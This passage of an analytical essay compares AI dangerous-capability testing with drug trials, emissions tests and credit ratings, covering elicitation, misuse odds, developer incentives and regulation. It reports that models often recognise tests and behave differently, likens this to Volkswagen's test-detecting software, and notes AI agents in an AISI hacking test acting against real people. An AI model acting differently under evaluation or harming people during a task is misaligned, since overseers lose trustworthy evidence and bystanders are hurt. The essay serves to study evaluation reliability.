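Patients have heart attacks whether or not anyone asks about them, but a model's abilities appear only when someone draws them out, and scores can rise sharply when testers try harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a standard test. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Drug trials have missed mild symptoms at about the rate that the standard test missed these exploits, but they could hardly miss 95% of heart attacks.

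Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because testers can't tell whether they have seen the model's best performance. Tests can't prove an upper limit, but a failed attempt can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same method reliably brings out that ability in similar models known to have it. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that tests could, with enough effort, assess whether people can misuse an existing model, since testers would only need to be better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. A developer can have that advantage because it can remove the model's safeguards and train it on dangerous tasks. It loses the advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or if someone steals them.

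Evidence of danger is easier to interpret in a capability test than in a drug trial. A model that breaks into a computer system once has proved that it can, whereas a single heart attack during a trial doesn't prove that the drug caused it. An AI developer therefore can't explain away a danger it has found as easily as a drug company can, although it has more room to avoid finding one.

Unlike drugs, AI models often recognise that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes a reassuring result less trustworthy. However, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

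### Users who want the harm

Patients do not try to have side effects. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician, points out that companies do not design drug trials to account for people who would use the product to harm others. Drugs also rarely hurt anyone except the people who take them.

A model developer has to rule out much rarer failures than most drug companies do, because people can deliberately seek those failures out. A drug that harms one patient in 10,000 does not harm the other 9,999. But if a model gives a dangerous answer to one harmful request in 10,000, someone who sends 10,000 independent requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, which they can pass on to others.

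The physician estimates that a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model. At $1 million per attempt, that would cost $3 billion, a hundred times the physician's figure for a late-stage drug trial. The estimate is probably too high, because one skilled team testing a model without its safeguards can be more informative than many ordinary attackers. Tests with amateurs are much cheaper, and an online game that challenges people to trick a model has attracted more than a million sessions.

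### Repeating the test

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a set of questions quickly and cheaply, whereas repeating a drug trial means recruiting new patients and waiting months or years for results. This is the best reason to trust an AI developer more than a drug company, because a developer that tests carelessly risks embarrassment if outsiders get a much higher score, as METR did with one Claude model.

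The check is weaker for the most important tests. Outsiders usually get a model only after release, with its safeguards on, so they may be unable to measure what it could do without those safeguards. Governments can also limit access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British government's testers received them.

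Some tests are also dangerous to run. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

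### Short-lived models and missing comparison groups

A drug on sale today is the same molecule that patients took in its trials, so evidence about it accumulates. Researchers could pool trials of rosiglitazone for more than a decade. AI developers replace their models within months, so evidence about each model has little time to accumulate. The physician notes that a company must run new studies if it modifies a drug, while AI developers often apply their safety results to uses they never tested.

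Test results can go out of date even if the model stays the same, as they did when GPT-4 Turbo got better tools. Developers try to allow for progress by watching for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the weaker and dangerous abilities could appear together, or that a model could gain both between two rounds of testing. Their objection is fair, although frequent releases give a developer that underestimated one model an early chance to notice its mistake.

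Most capability tests have no placebo group. This matters less than in a drug trial, because models do not break into computers by chance. But a developer needs a comparison group to support a claim that its model gives people no meaningful help. If a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about growing viruses, readers need to know whether biologists with internet access would get 20% or 80% right. Without that figure, the developer can describe almost any score as reassuring.

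### The incentive to show strong abilities

A company gains nothing by proving that its painkiller causes heart attacks, but an AI developer can benefit from reporting a dangerous ability because the same ability is often useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them, so a developer that reports this skill is also advertising its product. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that alarming results attract attention for both testers and developers, and that developers can choose which ones to feature in their model reports.

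Strong models can also bring political influence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's long-held view that leading in AI gives it a say in Washington. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can also do more to move its competitors towards safer practices.

These incentives make developers less likely to hide an impressive ability, but the most profitable result may be one just below a capability threshold, which impresses customers without delaying the release. The incentives also vary by skill. Many customers will pay for a model that is good at computer security, but few need one that can help grow dangerous viruses. A developer's finding that its model can't help make biological weapons therefore deserves much the same suspicion as a drug company's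 finding that its own drug is safe.

Disclosure can also hurt a developer. In early 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials grew more concerned, and that in June the US Commerce Department effectively banned two newer Anthropic models days after their launch. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that Amodei had basically told Washington "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse the company of hype and of seeking regulation that favours itself. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

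Even so, developers have continued to disclose dangerous abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic recently reported weaknesses in cryptography, and that in early December the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its own next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

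The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for safety. But no incident prompted it, so it doesn't show how the company would respond to a bad test result that threatened a finished product. Hashim's criticism of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn gives a reason for doubt. The bill was much weaker than a rival proposal, and Hashim thought it put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

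### What regulators can demand and forbid

A drug company must give regulators detailed trial data and cannot sell the drug until they approve it. Merck still sent the FDA a reassuring count of deaths in its Alzheimer trials, but the agency had enough information to notice the excess deaths in one trial and ask about them. AI regulators rarely have enough information to do the same, which makes a developer's finding that its model lacks a dangerous capability less trustworthy.

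The European Union has the strongest powers of the AI regimes compared here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it must find a reason to intervene.

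The US government has less formal power but has sometimes exerted more control. President Trump's June 2026 order for voluntary reviews gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet later that month OpenAI limited a new model to customers the administration had approved. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding who could use the latest models, although an official denied that it approved releases.

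Outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet because the White House did not publish the testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

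Hashim and colleagues compare three US bills that would give the government clearer powers. Congress has passed none of them.

| Regime | Approval before release | Who would check the product | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for drugs | Required | The FDA, using the company's data | Can refuse approval |
| EU AI Act | Not required | The Commission, if it chooses | Can restrict sale |
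| US order of June 2026 | Not required | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | None under the order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Required | Independent organisations | Could refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No licensing system | Independent organisations | Could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Could block dangerous models |

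The SAFE AI Act would provide the strongest check, because its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2 in the 18 months to November 2026.

### Vehicle emissions tests and credit ratings

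In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the problem by using portable equipment to measure emissions while driving the cars.

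Emissions tests resemble AI tests in two ways that drug trials do not. The product can behave differently when someone tests it, and outsiders can test it again in ordinary use. The analogy is weaker on intent, because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, while a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. A car also pollutes on every journey, so outsiders can find the fault in ordinary driving, but a model's dangerous ability may never show up in everyday use.

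Credit ratings are a better analogy for outside reviews. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds and can switch to another agency. The US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that AI testers who depend on developers for business could also become too favourable.

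That risk may soon grow. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers who can choose and dismiss their auditors will have the same kind of influence over them that bond issuers have over rating agencies. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing systems, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to play a larger role where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. Both conditions apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

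Harms reporting in drug trials shows better than emissions tests or credit ratings how evidence can be lost through vague questions, misleading categories, small samples and selective publication. Drug trials remain the closest comparison for someone reading a developer's negative finding. Emissions tests are more useful to people who design capability tests, and credit ratings show the risk of letting developers pay for the audits.
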